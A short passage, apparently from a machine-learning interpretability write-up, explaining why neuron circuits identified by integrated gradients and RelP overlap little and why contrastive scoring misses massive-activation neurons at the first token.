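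The small overlap also depends partly on the scoring method. The neuron circuits that integrated gradients and RelP identified for the same task overlapped by only 16 percent on average, similar to how different weight rows could produce the same refusals. Both methods compare each prompt with an altered version, so they miss neurons that are equally active on both, even if every task needs them.

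The neurons that produce massive activations are a likely example. They are very active at the first token, which is usually the same in both prompts. Because no tokens come before it, their activity there is usually the same too, so it adds nothing to their score for any task.
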